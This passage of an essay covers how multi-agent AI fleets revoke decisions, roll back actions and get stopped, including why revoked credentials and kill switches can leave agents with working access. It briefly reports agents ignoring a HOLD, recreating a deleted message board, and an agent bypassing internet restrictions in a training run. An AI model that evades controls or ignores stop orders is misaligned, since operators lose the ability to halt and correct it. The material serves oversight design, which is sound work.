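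Agents that are rethinking a decision are not carrying it out. Jennings cites experiments by Kinny and Georgeff in which agents that never reconsidered their plans did better than moderately cautious agents, which did better than very cautious ones. This held at every rate of change they tested, although Jennings adds that more sophisticated conventions for reconsidering become more valuable when conditions change quickly. These agents weren't language models, but since some language models readily change their answers after reading another agent's argument, it seems sensible to have them reopen a decision only for specified reasons.

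### Paying to leave

In the 1990s, the computer scientists Tuomas Sandholm and Victor Lesser proposed levelled commitment contracts for agents that represent different parties. Either side may leave such a contract without the other's consent if it pays a penalty agreed on in advance.

Suppose the contract between the kettle firm and Supplier B is worth €10,000 to each side, and the penalty for leaving it is €3,000. Another customer then offers Supplier B a deal worth €14,000, which it can accept only if it leaves the contract. Supplier B would get €14,000 − €3,000 = €11,000 by leaving, €1,000 more than by staying. A penalty above €4,000 would have kept it in the contract.

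Whether Supplier B's departure is good overall depends on the kettle firm's alternatives. If the firm's next-best supplier is worth only 5 to it, the firm ends up with 8, including the penalty of 3 that Supplier B pays. The two sides then get a total of 19, compared with 20 if both had stayed. A penalty of 5 would have covered the kettle firm's loss, and Supplier B would have stayed because leaving would have brought it only 9.

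A different problem arises if the kettle firm also has an outside offer worth 14. If Supplier B leaves first, the kettle firm receives the penalty and can take its own offer, for a total of 17. Suppose both sides have to choose at the same moment, and that the penalties cancel out if both leave. Their payoffs, with the kettle firm's first, are:

| | Supplier B stays | Supplier B leaves |
|---|---|---|
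| Kettle firm stays | 10 and 10 | 17 and 11 |
| Kettle firm leaves | 11 and 17 | 14 and 14 |

Each side would rather leave than have both stay, but it would gain more if the other left and paid the penalty. If the kettle firm thinks Supplier B will leave with probability q, it expects 11 + 3q from leaving and 10 + 7q from staying, so it does better to stay whenever q is more than 1/4. If each side leaves with probability 1/4, both stay 56% of the time (0.75²) and get 10 each, although they could have had 14 each by ending the contract together.

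Sandholm and Lesser showed that these contracts can still benefit both sides despite such waiting, and can allow deals that neither side would accept if it could never leave. The contracts are less useful inside one firm, where a penalty only moves money between the firm's own accounts. A penalty could also discourage the payments agent from reporting the missing certificate, so an agent that leaves because of a safety problem should not have to pay.

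### Replacing an entry without erasing it

Consensus procedures make each decision final, but a group can still change course by making a new decision that replaces the old one. In a log, the new decision gets its own number and names the entry it replaces:

- *Entry 41, Monday 10:40.* Supplier B replaces Supplier A. Reason: cut the cost of kettles by a tenth.
- *Entry 57, Wednesday 15:10.* Replaces entry 41. Supplier A is the kettle supplier again. Place no orders with Supplier B and pay it nothing further. Reason: no safety certificate.

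Both entries stay in the log. If the firm erased entry 41, an agent that still had "entry 41" in its context would look it up and find nothing, and it couldn't tell whether someone had revoked the decision or the log was incomplete. The firm also needs the old entry to find out which orders and payments followed from it.

Agents have to check that an entry is current immediately before they act on it. If the payments agent reads entry 41 at 15:08 and takes until 15:12 to prepare and send a payment, it will miss any change the group makes in between. The firm can prevent this by having its payment software require an entry number with every instruction and refuse the instruction if another entry has replaced that one. The software has to check the entry and send the payment in a single step, or a new entry could arrive between the two. This protects only systems that the firm controls. The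 bank will not check the log before it carries out an instruction it has already received.

Two agents might also try to replace entry 41 at the same time, one choosing Supplier A and the other Supplier C. As with the version numbers on the stock record, the log can accept the replacement that arrives first and reject the other.

Some decisions depend on others. The pricing agent cut the price to €42 because Supplier B was cheaper. If entry 43 records the new price and lists entry 41 as its basis, software can mark entry 43 for review as soon as entry 57 arrives. The software shouldn't cancel the price cut automatically, because the firm may want to keep the lower price for other reasons. *PACMI* (2026) proposes a similar method for an agent's memory. The system links each memory to the evidence behind it, and when new evidence invalidates one memory, it follows the links to find others affected.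 It keeps the old memories as history, but checks whether a request relies on one of them before the agent answers.

### Whether agents act on outdated information

Recent tests suggest that agents often rely on outdated information even when they have access to the correction. *STALE* (2026) examines cases in which an assistant's memory holds both an old fact and a later one. In one case, a user had lived in Seattle for years and then settled in Austin. The assistant could recognise the move when asked directly. But when someone asked it for neighbourhood resources in Seattle, its memory search ranked an old note about Seattle first and the best note about Austin tenth, and its answer began with advice about Seattle.

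In another case, the assistant saw both the outdated note, which ranked first, and the correction, which ranked second. It answered correctly when the question left the matter open, but not when the question assumed the old fact was true. The researchers picked these cases to show how such errors happen, so the cases aren't evidence of how common the errors are.

*When Does Memory Help?* (2026) reports a pilot study of agents that use tools. In 55 of the harder episodes, the memory system retrieved the latest value and gave it to the agent, but the agent ignored it in 25 of them (45%). Improving the memory search barely changed this. Even agents with a clean, complete transcript ignored up to half of the facts in episodes that involved several.

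The same study added outdated records to the agents' memory. After correction for multiple comparisons, these records clearly harmed only one of the memory systems. Weaker evidence suggested that they harmed systems using a language model to extract facts more than those using fixed patterns, because the fixed patterns rejected many of the corrupted records.

Both studies tested agents' memory of facts. Neither tested whether a fleet stops acting on a decision after the group formally withdraws it, so the 45% does not estimate how many agents would ignore a revocation. A clearly marked withdrawal might work better than a fact that an agent has to notice for itself. It might also work worse if the agent sees its peers still following the old decision, and many agents did violate a HOLD on the July message board. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 435 works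 on agents with lasting memory and found that researchers had focused more on storing and retrieving information than on controlling, repairing or giving it up.

The *STALE* cases suggest avoiding instructions that presuppose an old decision, as the question about Seattle did. Instead of "order 2,000 more kettles from Supplier B", the firm can write "order 2,000 more kettles from the current supplier", which makes the agent look up who that is. The firm can also have the log show only current entries unless an agent asks for the history. The ignored values in the pilot study are still a good reason to keep the check in the payment software as well, where it doesn't depend on what the agent remembers.

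### How long an objection window should be

A decision is easiest to revoke before anyone has acted on it. An objection window delays action after a decision is announced so that others can block it. In July, one of OpenAI's agents gave its peers about 40 seconds to veto a proposal, and none of them answered.

We can estimate how often such a short window would work. Suppose five agents each check the message board at random times, once every ten minutes on average, and any of them would object to a bad decision on reading it. If n agents check once every T minutes on average, the probability that at least one of them checks within a window of t minutes is

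P = 1 − e^(−nt/T).

With five agents and a 40-second window, nt/T is 5 × 0.667 / 10 = 0.333, so the probability is 0.28. With a ten-minute window, it is 0.99. To catch 95% of bad decisions, the group would need a window of about six minutes.

These figures assume that every agent recognises the error. If each has only a one-in-five chance of doing so, independently of the others, the five agents together do only as well as one agent that always recognises it, and they catch the error within the ten-minute window with probability 0.63. A longer window can make up for this, but not for a blind spot that all the agents share. If there is a 30% chance that none of them would recognise the problem, they will catch at most 70% of errors, however long the window is.

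The right length for the window also depends on how long the firm can wait. On Monday morning, the kettle firm had nine days' stock, and Supplier B could deliver in six. The firm could have announced its choice, left the window open until Wednesday evening and still received the kettles before it ran out. The purchasing manager discovered the missing certificate on Wednesday afternoon, so this window would have prevented the deposit, the price cut, the emails and the cancellation of Supplier A's order. It would have worked only because a person could object, since none of the five agents had noticed the problem.

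A decision that is easy to undo may not need a window. If an emergency leaves no time for one, the agents could take a temporary step that is easy to undo and leave the larger decision open.

### How many objections should block a decision

Letting any single agent veto a decision helps the group catch errors, but it also blocks good decisions. Suppose 100 agents can each veto a proposal, and each wrongly objects to a sound one 1% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that nobody objects to a sound proposal is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, so the group blocks 63% of sound proposals.

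Requiring more than one objection reduces this quickly. The table also shows the share of bad decisions the group blocks when each agent has a 10% chance of noticing the problem and when it has a 2% chance.

| Objections needed | Sound decisions blocked | Bad decisions blocked (10% notice) | Bad decisions blocked (2% notice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | Over 99.9% | 87% |
| 2 | 26% | Over 99.9% | 60% |
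| 3 | 8% | 99.8% | 32% |
| 4 | 2% | 99.2% | 14% |

A threshold of four objections works very well for problems that many agents can notice, but badly when few can. If only one agent has read to the end of Supplier B's offer, its objection would fail even with a threshold of two. It might be better to let one objection pause the decision while someone checks the reason for it. "The offer lists the certificate as pending" is easy to check, and the group could block the purchase if it is true and otherwise continue within minutes.

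These calculations change if the agents make the same mistakes. In the extreme case, all 100 copies object to the same 1% of sound decisions. A rule that lets any one copy veto a decision then blocks only that 1%, and requiring more objections makes no difference. Agents in real fleets probably share some of their mistakes but not all.

Gilbert's basic rule would require every agent to agree before the group can revoke a decision. In a group of 100 agents, if each independently refuses by mistake 1% of the time, 63% of justified revocations fail. It can therefore make sense to require less support to revoke a decision than to adopt it, especially if the group would return to a safe arrangement such as its previous supplier. But if the threshold for revoking is too low, a small minority can keep ending decisions that the majority then adopts again. The group can limit this by requiring new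 information before anyone reopens the same question.

### Expiry dates and scheduled reviews

Objections and revocations depend on someone noticing a problem, whereas an expiry date ends a decision at a fixed time unless the group renews it. If the kettle firm chose suppliers for a week at a time, a choice that became wrong without anyone noticing would last at most another seven days, and about three and a half on average if it was equally likely to become wrong at any point in the week. An agent that never received a revocation notice would also stop on time, as long as it or the software it acts through checks the date.

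Expiry dates end good decisions as well as bad ones. The group must spend time renewing the good ones, and it needs to know what happens if it forgets. If the kettle decision lapsed, the firm could return to Supplier A or buy nothing until someone decides. Going without a supplier for a day would probably do little harm, but a lapsed decision about who answers urgent safety complaints could do a great deal. An expiry date, like a revocation, stops only new actions.

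A scheduled review keeps a decision in force while the group reconsiders it. This suits decisions that must not lapse, but a bad decision survives if the review never takes place or the agents approve it without much thought. Each agent should record its choice before it sees the others', to keep the group from simply repeating its old majority.

For a decision like the change of supplier, the firm could combine these rules. It could wait two or three days before the first payment, let one objection with a checkable reason pause the purchase, and have the decision expire just before the next large order. The agents would then have to look for the certificate again before committing more money.

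## Undoing what the agents have already done

After the kettle firm revokes its choice of Supplier B, its agents stop acting on that choice, but Supplier B still has the deposit and 1,900 customers still have the wrong email. How much the firm can fix depends on what each action changed and who has seen or used the result since.

### What it takes to undo an action

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts an agent's actions into four classes. An idempotent action changes nothing outside the agent, so there is nothing to undo. A reversible action has an exact inverse, as when an agent deletes a file it has just created. A compensable action has no inverse, but a further action can bring about an acceptable state. An irreversible action has no remedy, or only an impractical one. The term "idempotent" is slightly misleading here, because programmers usually use it for an action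 that has the same effect whether it is done once or twice. Setting a kettle's price to €42 in a shop is idempotent in that sense, but it does change something outside the agent.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, use five classes, R0 to R4, adding one for actions that an agent can't repair without a person, an outside process or open-ended effort. They count a restoration as exact only if the full earlier state is on record, the agent can write it back without help, and nobody outside has seen or acted on the change.

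| What reversal requires | Zhai and colleagues | Waghmare and Sufi | Example at the kettle firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Idempotent | R0, no effect | Reading Supplier B's offer |
| Exact restoration | Reversible | R1, restorable | Editing a private draft of the stock plan |
| A compensating action | Compensable | R2, compensable at a known cost | Reserving warehouse space that the firm can cancel for a fixed fee |
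| Other people's help or open-ended effort | No separate class | R3, hard to recover | Paying a deposit without agreed refund terms |
| No remedy exists | Irreversible | R4, irreversible | Telling a competitor what Supplier A charges |

The two schemes classify email differently. Zhai and colleagues class a sent email as compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction. Waghmare and Sufi put any message meant for outsiders in R4, since deleting it doesn't make its readers forget it. Which classification fits depends on the email's contents. The firm's customers mainly need the right delivery date, and a correction gives them that. If the email had revealed that the firm pays €18 for a kettle it sells for €42, a second email wouldn't make customers forget the difference.

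Zhai and colleagues give a settled payment as an example of an irreversible action. Under Waghmare and Sufi's definitions, a payment's class depends on its terms. It would be in R2 if the contract let the firm cancel for a known fee, and in R3 if the firm had to negotiate a refund. An operator therefore can't classify an action from the tool's name alone. Waghmare and Sufi also closed browser tabs containing unsaved text and reopened them. Text in a plain text box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and text in a rich-text editor was lost in all three browsers.

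Waghmare and Sufi, who work for the Singapore company Two Much Labs, labelled 536 tools that agents can use through MCP according to how hard the tools' effects are to undo. Their software followed the written rules in all 738 checks, but the expected answers came from the same rules, so this shows only that the program works as intended. Sufi then reviewed a sample of the labels, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had suggested. Of the 148 tools Sufi rated, 75 kept their original class and 67 moved to a class whose effects are harder to undo. Even with written definitions, the ratings depend heavily on what the reviewer assumes about who might see a change and who could repair it.

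Zhai and colleagues gave an agent running on DeepSeek-V3 simulated tools with class labels, and had it plan events, arrange travel or publish reports. Partway through, the user changed the request so that it conflicted with something the agent had already done. Their method returns to the point just before the earliest conflicting action that has no exact inverse, repairs what came after it and plans again from there. Across 1,008 runs of this and four other methods, it scored 3.07 out of 5 and discarded 0.8 completed steps per run. Undoing everything and starting again scored 3.17 but discarded 11.4 steps, and carrying on without undoing anything scored 2.78. The researchers supplied the labels, so the test shows the benefit of having them but not whether agents could assign them correctly.

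### Running a plan backwards

Databases had a related problem in the 1980s. A long transaction could keep shorter ones waiting for the records it was using. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, proposed splitting it into a series of short transactions that other work can run between. They called such a series a saga. Each forward step T has a compensating step C. If step j fails without changing anything, the system runs

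T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ₋₁, Cⱼ₋₁, …, C₂, C₁.

Either every step succeeds, or compensating steps make up for the ones that succeeded before the failure. Running the compensating steps in reverse order avoids removing something that a later step still relies on.

The kettle firm's case is slightly different, because all seven actions succeeded and the firm discovered the problem afterwards. The same pairs of steps are still useful. Here they are with the latest action first:

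| Action | Compensating action | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| 7. Email 1,900 customers | Send a correction | Customers have read two conflicting emails |
| 6. Cut the price from €45 to €42 | Put the price back | 130 customers have paid €3 less, or €390 in total |
| 5. Instruct the bank to pay €50,400 on Friday | Cancel the instruction | Nothing, if the bank hasn't paid yet |
| 4. Pay a deposit of €21,600 | Ask for a refund | A fee, or the loss of the whole deposit |
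| 3. Reserve warehouse space | Release it | A cancellation charge |
| 2. Order 4,000 kettles from Supplier B | Cancel the order | A claim for compensation by Supplier B |
| 1. Cancel 3,000 kettles from Supplier A | Order them again | A later delivery or a higher price |

Undoing the steps in strict reverse order would be a poor choice. The bank transfer has a deadline, so the payments agent should cancel it before anyone writes to customers. Supplier B is unlikely to return a deposit while the order stands, so the firm has to cancel the order first. The firm had only nine days' stock on Monday, so it should reorder from Supplier A without waiting for a refund. If the manager had discovered the missing certificate on Saturday, the bank would already have sent the €50,400, and the firm would have to recover the full €72,000 from Supplier B.

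*Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out that a compensating action needs its own permissions and can itself fail. An error message also doesn't prove that an action had no effect. If the bank's system returns an error after the payments agent sends the deposit, the money may still have left the account. The agent should check the account before it pays again or asks for a refund.

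Restarting an agent from a saved checkpoint creates a similar risk. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a restored agent can repeat actions it completed after the checkpoint, including payments. Ordinary software prevents this by attaching the same identifier to every attempt at an action, so the receiver can ignore duplicates. A language model writes the request again each time, so an identifier based on its wording may not match. The kettle firm could instead base the identifier on the decision, for example "deposit for entry 41", and have its payment software accept each identifier only once.

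### Agreeing first or compensating later

Two-phase commit avoids partial execution by holding changes back until every participant is ready. It works like this:

1. A coordinator asks each participant to prepare its change without making it final. Each participant replies yes or no.
2. If every reply is yes, the coordinator tells them all to go ahead. Otherwise it tells them all to discard their changes.

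If Supplier B can't deliver or the budget is too small, nothing has happened yet and nobody needs a refund. But participants must keep goods, money or records reserved while they wait. If the coordinator stops responding, a participant that has replied yes can't safely proceed or withdraw on its own. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) uses sagas for language-model agents because of this risk and the extra coordination. Outside companies must also offer a way to prepare a change. A hotel may hold a room for a day, but an email service has no equivalent step that involves the recipient.

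Two-phase commit would have given the kettle firm a pause in which software or a person could have looked for the certificate before any money left. Without that check, it wouldn't have prevented the mistake, because all five agents would have replied yes.

An operator can combine the two approaches by choosing between them for each class of action. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that books a flight, a hotel and a car and then emails a confirmation. The system lets the agent make the reservations at once but holds the email in a queue. If the flight booking fails, the system cancels the other reservations and discards the email. If everything succeeds, it checks that no earlier work on the same resources is unfinished, and then sends the email. It cancels the transaction if another agent has meanwhile changed something the plan relied on.

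Holding actions back until the end still doesn't guarantee that they will all succeed. If two emails are waiting, the first may go out and the second fail. The agent also can't use the reply to a message it hasn't sent. The kettle firm can't wait until the end to ask Supplier B for a price, because the rest of the plan depends on the answer.

### When other agents have used the result

A saga's list of steps can omit actions that other agents took because of those steps. Suppose the stock agent had also cancelled a delivery of toasters to make room for the 4,000 kettles. Releasing the warehouse space would not restore the toaster delivery. Someone would have to notice that one agent's order had led to another agent's cancellation.

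The firm also shouldn't undo everything that happened after Monday morning. A failed run can contain a chain of results that depend on a mistake alongside sound work that doesn't, as *Dittany* (2026) describes. The method in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) separates the two in five stages:

1. Link each item in an agent's memory to the steps and actions that used it.
2. Starting from the faulty item, follow the links to everything it may have affected.
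3. Keep any result that has independent support from a trusted source.
4. Decide which memories to delete or set aside, and which steps to cancel, repeat or keep.
5. Repeat only the affected steps that matter for the final answer.

At the kettle firm, the price cut would appear in the second stage because the pricing agent based it on Supplier B's lower cost. If the agent had also recorded that a rival charges €42, the third stage might keep the new price. The method repairs the agents' own records but can't undo irreversible effects outside them. It also depends on the links being complete. If the pricing agent had heard about the €18 in a message that nobody saved, the search could miss the price cut.

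Undoing one agent's work can damage another's. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, made a later change to a different paragraph, and then tried to remove the agent's edit. Restoring the saved copy erased the later change in all four versions of the test. A method that compared the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file removed only the agent's edit. When both changes were on the same line, it left the file alone so that someone could decide. They found the same danger in a database, where deleting a table the agent had created made the database look exactly as it had before, but also deleted a row someone had added since.

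The kettle firm should therefore remove the 4,000 expected kettles from its current stock file. Restoring Monday's copy would lose every delivery recorded on Tuesday. The firm could also list the facts that the repair must leave unchanged. *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which users name such facts and a separate program checks the screen for them after the agent has acted. In a benchmark of 36 tasks, the system met the users' conditions more reliably than ordinary agents did, but it used more computation.

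### What tests of rollback systems have found

Chang and Geng's SagaLLM applies sagas to several agents at once. It stores the data the agents are working on, a log of their operations and reasoning, and a graph of which operations depend on which. Separate agents with short contexts check the results. When a check fails, the system uses the graph to decide which operations to compensate and in what order.

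Chang and Geng tested SagaLLM in March 2025 on planning problems. In one, a family has to cook and collect relatives before a 6 p.m. Thanksgiving dinner, but the father's flight arrives three hours late. Claude 3.7, working alone, produced a new schedule that left the oven unattended, halved the drive to the airport, shortened the preparation time and moved dinner to 6:30. SagaLLM instead returns everyone to the last saved state, combines the old constraints with the new ones and reschedules. They report that it planned more consistently than models working alone. The dinner problem tests whether a system keeps track of constraints while it replans, but it involves no real booking or payment, so it provides little evidence that SagaLLM could undo one.

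*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026), which proposes a competing system, criticises SagaLLM for using a language model to find the compensating action and its inputs. A model could make up a cancellation procedure. An operator can avoid this by listing each tool's compensating action in advance, but will need to update the list when the tools change.

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes how STRATUS, which repairs faults in cloud computing systems, divides a repair into limited transactions and saves a checkpoint for each. An undo agent keeps a stack of every action taken across the system. STRATUS then uses a single measure of the fault's severity to decide whether to keep the changes or have the undo agent reverse them, so it can try a repair and undo it if it makes matters worse. The approach suits faults whose severity can be measured, but the kettle firm has no measure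 that would have shown a problem when it chose Supplier B. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) lists this kind of rollback among several recommended practices for agents, but cautions that the evidence for them comes mainly from code repositories and test environments.

Mohammadi and colleagues measured this more directly by having GPT-4.1 handle customer-service tasks for a shop while 30% of its tool calls developed faults. With Atomix, it completed 17 of 30 tasks (57%) without leaving stray effects. Restarting from a checkpoint did about as well, with 16 (53%). The rates for six other methods, including a saga that relied on compensation, were between 0% and 7%. In a separate test, Atomix blocked all 500 messages that should not have gone out and released all 500 that should have, whereas restoring a checkpoint can't undo an email that has already been sent.

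These results depend on correct labels, since Atomix would send an email immediately if someone had mislabeled it as reversible. The researchers also built simplified versions of the rival methods, so the original systems may perform differently. Even the best result left 13 of 30 tasks unfinished or with something to clean up, though the fault rate was deliberately high.

Research on rollback is still uncommon. In their survey of agents with lasting memory, Ding and colleagues call rollback "the rarest capability" for handling stored information. They mapped the research without attempting a complete count, so the survey doesn't show how many agents in commercial use can undo their actions. New tests may help fill the gap. *UndoBench* (2026) pairs 36 business workflows with 36 kinds of fault to measure recovery separately from ordinary competence.

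### What the ability to undo is worth

A high success rate for each repair can still leave a group with a low chance of repairing everything. If a decision led to 20 actions and the agents can repair each with probability 0.95, independently of the others, the chance that they repair all 20 is

0.95²⁰ = 0.36.

If agents have 20 actions to repair and each repair succeeds 95% of the time, one action stays unrepaired on average. For a 90% chance of repairing all 20, each repair would need to succeed 99.5% of the time. With only five actions, a 95% success rate would give a 77% chance of repairing them all. It may therefore be easier to take fewer actions before checking a decision than to make every repair more reliable.

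Being able to undo an error can also make a risky choice worthwhile. Suppose a choice gains 10 with probability 0.8 and otherwise loses 50. Its expected value is

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 50 = −2,

so the group should decline it. If the group can undo the error for a total cost of 5, the value becomes

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 = 7.

The difference is 9, but the ability to undo is worth only 7 to the group, because without it the group would have declined the choice and got 0.

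This assumes that the group always notices the error in time and that the repair works. If the probability of both is r, and the group otherwise loses the full 50, the value is −2 + 9r. The choice is worth making if r is above 2/9, or about 22%. With the 36% from the first calculation, it would be worth about 1.2, if we count a partial repair as no better than none. An unreliable way to undo errors can still be useful, but an operator who assumes it always works will overestimate the choice's value by almost 6.

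### Leaving irreversible steps until last

Zhai and colleagues recommend postponing irreversible steps. Errors found before those steps are much easier to repair. The kettle firm could have compared offers, reserved goods without a deposit, and drafted the email and the price change on Monday. It could then have waited for the certificate before cancelling Supplier A's order, paying Supplier B and writing to customers.

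The firm can also ask for more agreement before these last steps. With a gain of 10 and a loss of L, a choice is worth making if its probability of being right is above

L / (L + 10).

If an error would lose the group 50, a choice needs at least an 83% chance of being right. If the group can undo the error at a loss of 5, the choice needs only a 33% chance. With the five independent voters in the earlier example, a 3–2 majority is right 70% of the time, which is enough only if the group can undo the error. A 4–1 majority is right 93% of the time, which is enough in both cases.

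Copies of one model that often repeat the same answer may be right less than 83% of the time, even when they are unanimous. In the earlier example, such a group was right only 74% of the time. A certificate may therefore be more useful than extra votes for an irreversible step.

The main objection is that waiting and asking also have downsides. Suppose a two-day check would raise the probability of being right from 0.8 to 0.95. The value of the irreversible choice would rise from −2 to 7. The check is worth up to 7 because the group could decline the choice and get 0 without it. If the group could undo the error at a loss of 5, the value would rise only from 7 to 9.25, and a check whose downsides exceeded 2.25 would be wasteful. It makes sense to apply the rule strictly to steps that are hard to undo and not to apply it to the rest.

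Kang and colleagues built POLAR, a system that blocks any change it can't find a good enough way to undo. In tests with six models on three kinds of customer service, it improved the average score in only eight of the 18 combinations. Four models gained 0.11 to 0.18 points out of 1 on airline tasks, where a wrong booking can be hard to reverse. On retail tasks, though, the score of Qwen3.5-27B fell from 0.38 to 0.17. The scores measured completed tasks and not the harm POLAR may have prevented, so they don't show whether its caution was worthwhile.

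Asking people for approval also takes up their time. Waghmare and Sufi applied their rules to recordings of 1,209 harmless runs and found that the software would have asked for approval 1,904 times. Under a simpler rule, based on whether a tool reads or changes data, it would have asked 1,895 times. Someone who receives that many requests may begin to approve them without reading them. Keeping options open can also be expensive. If the kettle firm had left Supplier A's order in place until it was sure of Supplier B, it might have ended up with 7,000 kettles.

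## Stopping a fleet and withdrawing its permissions

Revoking a decision and repairing its effects take time, and the agents can do more damage in the meantime. If they ignore the revocation, or if the operator can't tell which of them are acting on the bad decision, the operator may have to stop them all. One person can stop five agents by hand, but to stop 5,000, the operator needs to know beforehand what to switch off and in what order.

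### What the operator has to reach

Shutting down the agents that are running now is only part of a stop. They may have started other agents, put jobs in a queue for later and left notes from which a new agent could resume the work. Their credentials, meaning the passwords and access tokens that give them entry to other services, may also still work. An operator could deal with all of these in the following order:

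1. Block new starts by pausing the queue, any scheduled jobs and any software that restarts failed agents.
2. Withdraw the agents' credentials.
3. Shut down the running agents and every agent they have started.
4. Cancel work that outsiders have already accepted, such as a bank transfer due on Friday.
5. Save a copy of the shared notes for investigators, then mark the bad decisions as revoked in the working version.
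6. Check the records of the services that the agents used, to confirm that activity has ended.

An operator that skips the first step may never finish the third. If each of 5,000 agents starts one new agent an hour, about 83 new ones appear every minute, so an operator that shuts down 80 a minute falls behind. The second step matters because the operator's list of agents may be incomplete, and an agent missing from it can do much less without credentials. Without the fourth and fifth steps, the kettle firm's bank transfer would still go out and its log would still name Supplier B. Cleaning up the notes may not be enough if new agents have the same reasons to write them again, as OpenAI's agents did when they rebuilt their message board.

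The order can change with the deadlines. If the manager discovers the problem an hour before the transfer, they should cancel the transfer first. Withdrawing every credential also disables any agent that could make repairs, so the firm should keep a separate set of credentials for a person or a trusted repair agent.

### Why a disabled agent may still have access

An access token is a string that a program presents to a service to show that it has permission. Under OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard, an authorization server issues these tokens. An agent may also hold a refresh token, which it exchanges for a new access token when the old one expires.

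*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) explains that whether an operator can cancel an access token early depends on how the service checks it. Some tokens refer to a record on the authorization server. The service looks up the record at every request, so it detects a revocation the next time the agent makes one. Other tokens are self-contained, and the service can accept them without contacting the server. It will keep accepting them until they expire unless the server has another way to notify it. The standard requires servers to support revoking refresh tokens but only recommends the same for access tokens. An operator can therefore revoke an agent's refresh token and still leave the agent with a working access token.

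The server's success code also doesn't confirm that a token was revoked, because the server sends the same code when the token it received was invalid. A script that sent 5,000 mistyped tokens would therefore report complete success. If the server replies that it is unavailable, the operator has to assume that the token still works.

Each revocation request under this standard identifies one token and must come from the program that received it. The server may cancel related tokens too, but an operator with thousands of separately authorised agents could need thousands of requests. *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposes letting a security tool ask a server to revoke all of a user's tokens at once. The proposal was still a draft in February 2026.

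Okta, a company that manages logins for other firms, documents the same gap in its own product for AI agents. To use its "kill switch", an administrator disables the agent's record, the linked application and the associated authorization server by hand. The agent then can't get new tokens, but its existing tokens stay valid until they expire or the administrator revokes them. Suspicious behaviour doesn't trigger the switch. Until Okta releases automatic triggers, it advises customers who need a fast response to set up alerts and keep a written procedure for their staff.

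Okta's marketing is less clear about the difference. Its datasheet describes an "instant kill switch to prevent new token requests", which is accurate but easy to misread as also revoking existing tokens. In an announcement, Okta described another feature, Universal Logout for AI Agents, as able to revoke all access tokens instantly. An operator can test its own setup by disabling a test agent and trying the agent's current token at each service.

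### How much a fleet can do after the order to stop

Suppose 5,000 agents each act once a minute, using tokens that last 60 minutes. The operator blocks renewal but doesn't revoke the tokens already issued. If their ages are spread evenly, they have 30 minutes left on average, so the agents can take another 5,000 × 30 = 150,000 actions. In general, N agents that each act r times a minute on tokens lasting L minutes can still take

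N × r × L / 2

actions. If all the agents had just received fresh tokens, the number would be twice as high.

A lease is a permission that lapses unless the agent renews it. With two-minute leases, the agents could take only about 5,000 more actions after renewal was blocked. But they would depend much more on the renewal service. The table shows the effect of a ten-minute failure of that service, during which the agents would normally have taken 50,000 actions.

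| Lifetime of each permission | Further actions after the operator blocks renewal | Renewals per minute in normal use | Actions lost if the renewal service fails for ten minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 150,000 | 83 | About 4,200 |
| 10 minutes | 25,000 | 500 | 25,000 |
| 2 minutes | 5,000 | 2,500 | 45,000 |

With two-minute leases, the whole fleet stops within two minutes of such a failure, and some agents will be partway through a payment. Renewing every minute would leave each agent with at least a minute on its lease at all times. This would keep the agents running through very short failures, but it would double the number of renewals and allow 7,500 actions after a block.

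The operator could also let agents continue on expired permissions while the service is down, but then any agent that brought down the service would disable the stop. In July, OpenAI's agents made a shared server fail just by using it heavily. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes the opposite rule, that an action goes ahead only if every applicable control has approved it. Tallam also gives each permission its own expiry time. The kettle firm could use two-minute leases for payments and one-hour leases for reading the stock record.

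Tallam's design also covers agents that start other agents. An agent can use a permission only if everyone in the chain that delegated it still holds it. If the buying agent may place orders until 15:00 and starts a helper with permission until 16:00, the helper also has to stop ordering at 15:00. The operator can stop a whole chain of helpers by withdrawing the permission at the top. In Tallam's tests, the software that makes these decisions narrowed permissions correctly every time, but Tallam has not yet tested the full design on working agents.

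Short leases limit only what happens after the operator decides to stop, and that decision can take much longer than a token lasts. On 20 September, an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs got around its internet restrictions. The run was expected to stop automatically but didn't, which caused confusion about whether it should have stopped at all. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. In that time, the 5,000 agents in our example would take 750,000 actions. Shortening their tokens' lifetime from 60 minutes to two would reduce the total only from 900,000 to 755,000.

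A rule for doubtful cases can shorten the delay. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives one for likely violations of a critical security boundary. The monitoring system pages the safety, security and research teams, who should pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If this rule covered the September alert, staff missed the deadline by about two hours. Reid and colleagues recommend letting reviewers stop an agent, pause a workflow, withdraw its tools or switch to manual operation, because reviewers without these powers can approve actions but can't meaningfully intervene.

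A fleet can still do a lot in thirty minutes, and OpenAI concluded after the attack on Hugging Face that safeguards must "operate at the speed of the AI agents themselves". Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier that does this in cybersecurity tests. When it detects an attempt to escape the test environment, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Checking everything takes a lot of computation, though. OpenAI estimates that its own monitoring adds roughly 20% to what the monitored models use.

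### Stopping at once or in stages

An immediate stop prevents further harm but abandons half-finished work. For example, a payments agent might have sent a deposit without recording it. In a staged stop, the operator first shuts down the agents that have nothing in progress. The rest may finish what they have begun or take compensating actions, but may not start anything new. After a fixed time, the operator shuts them down too.

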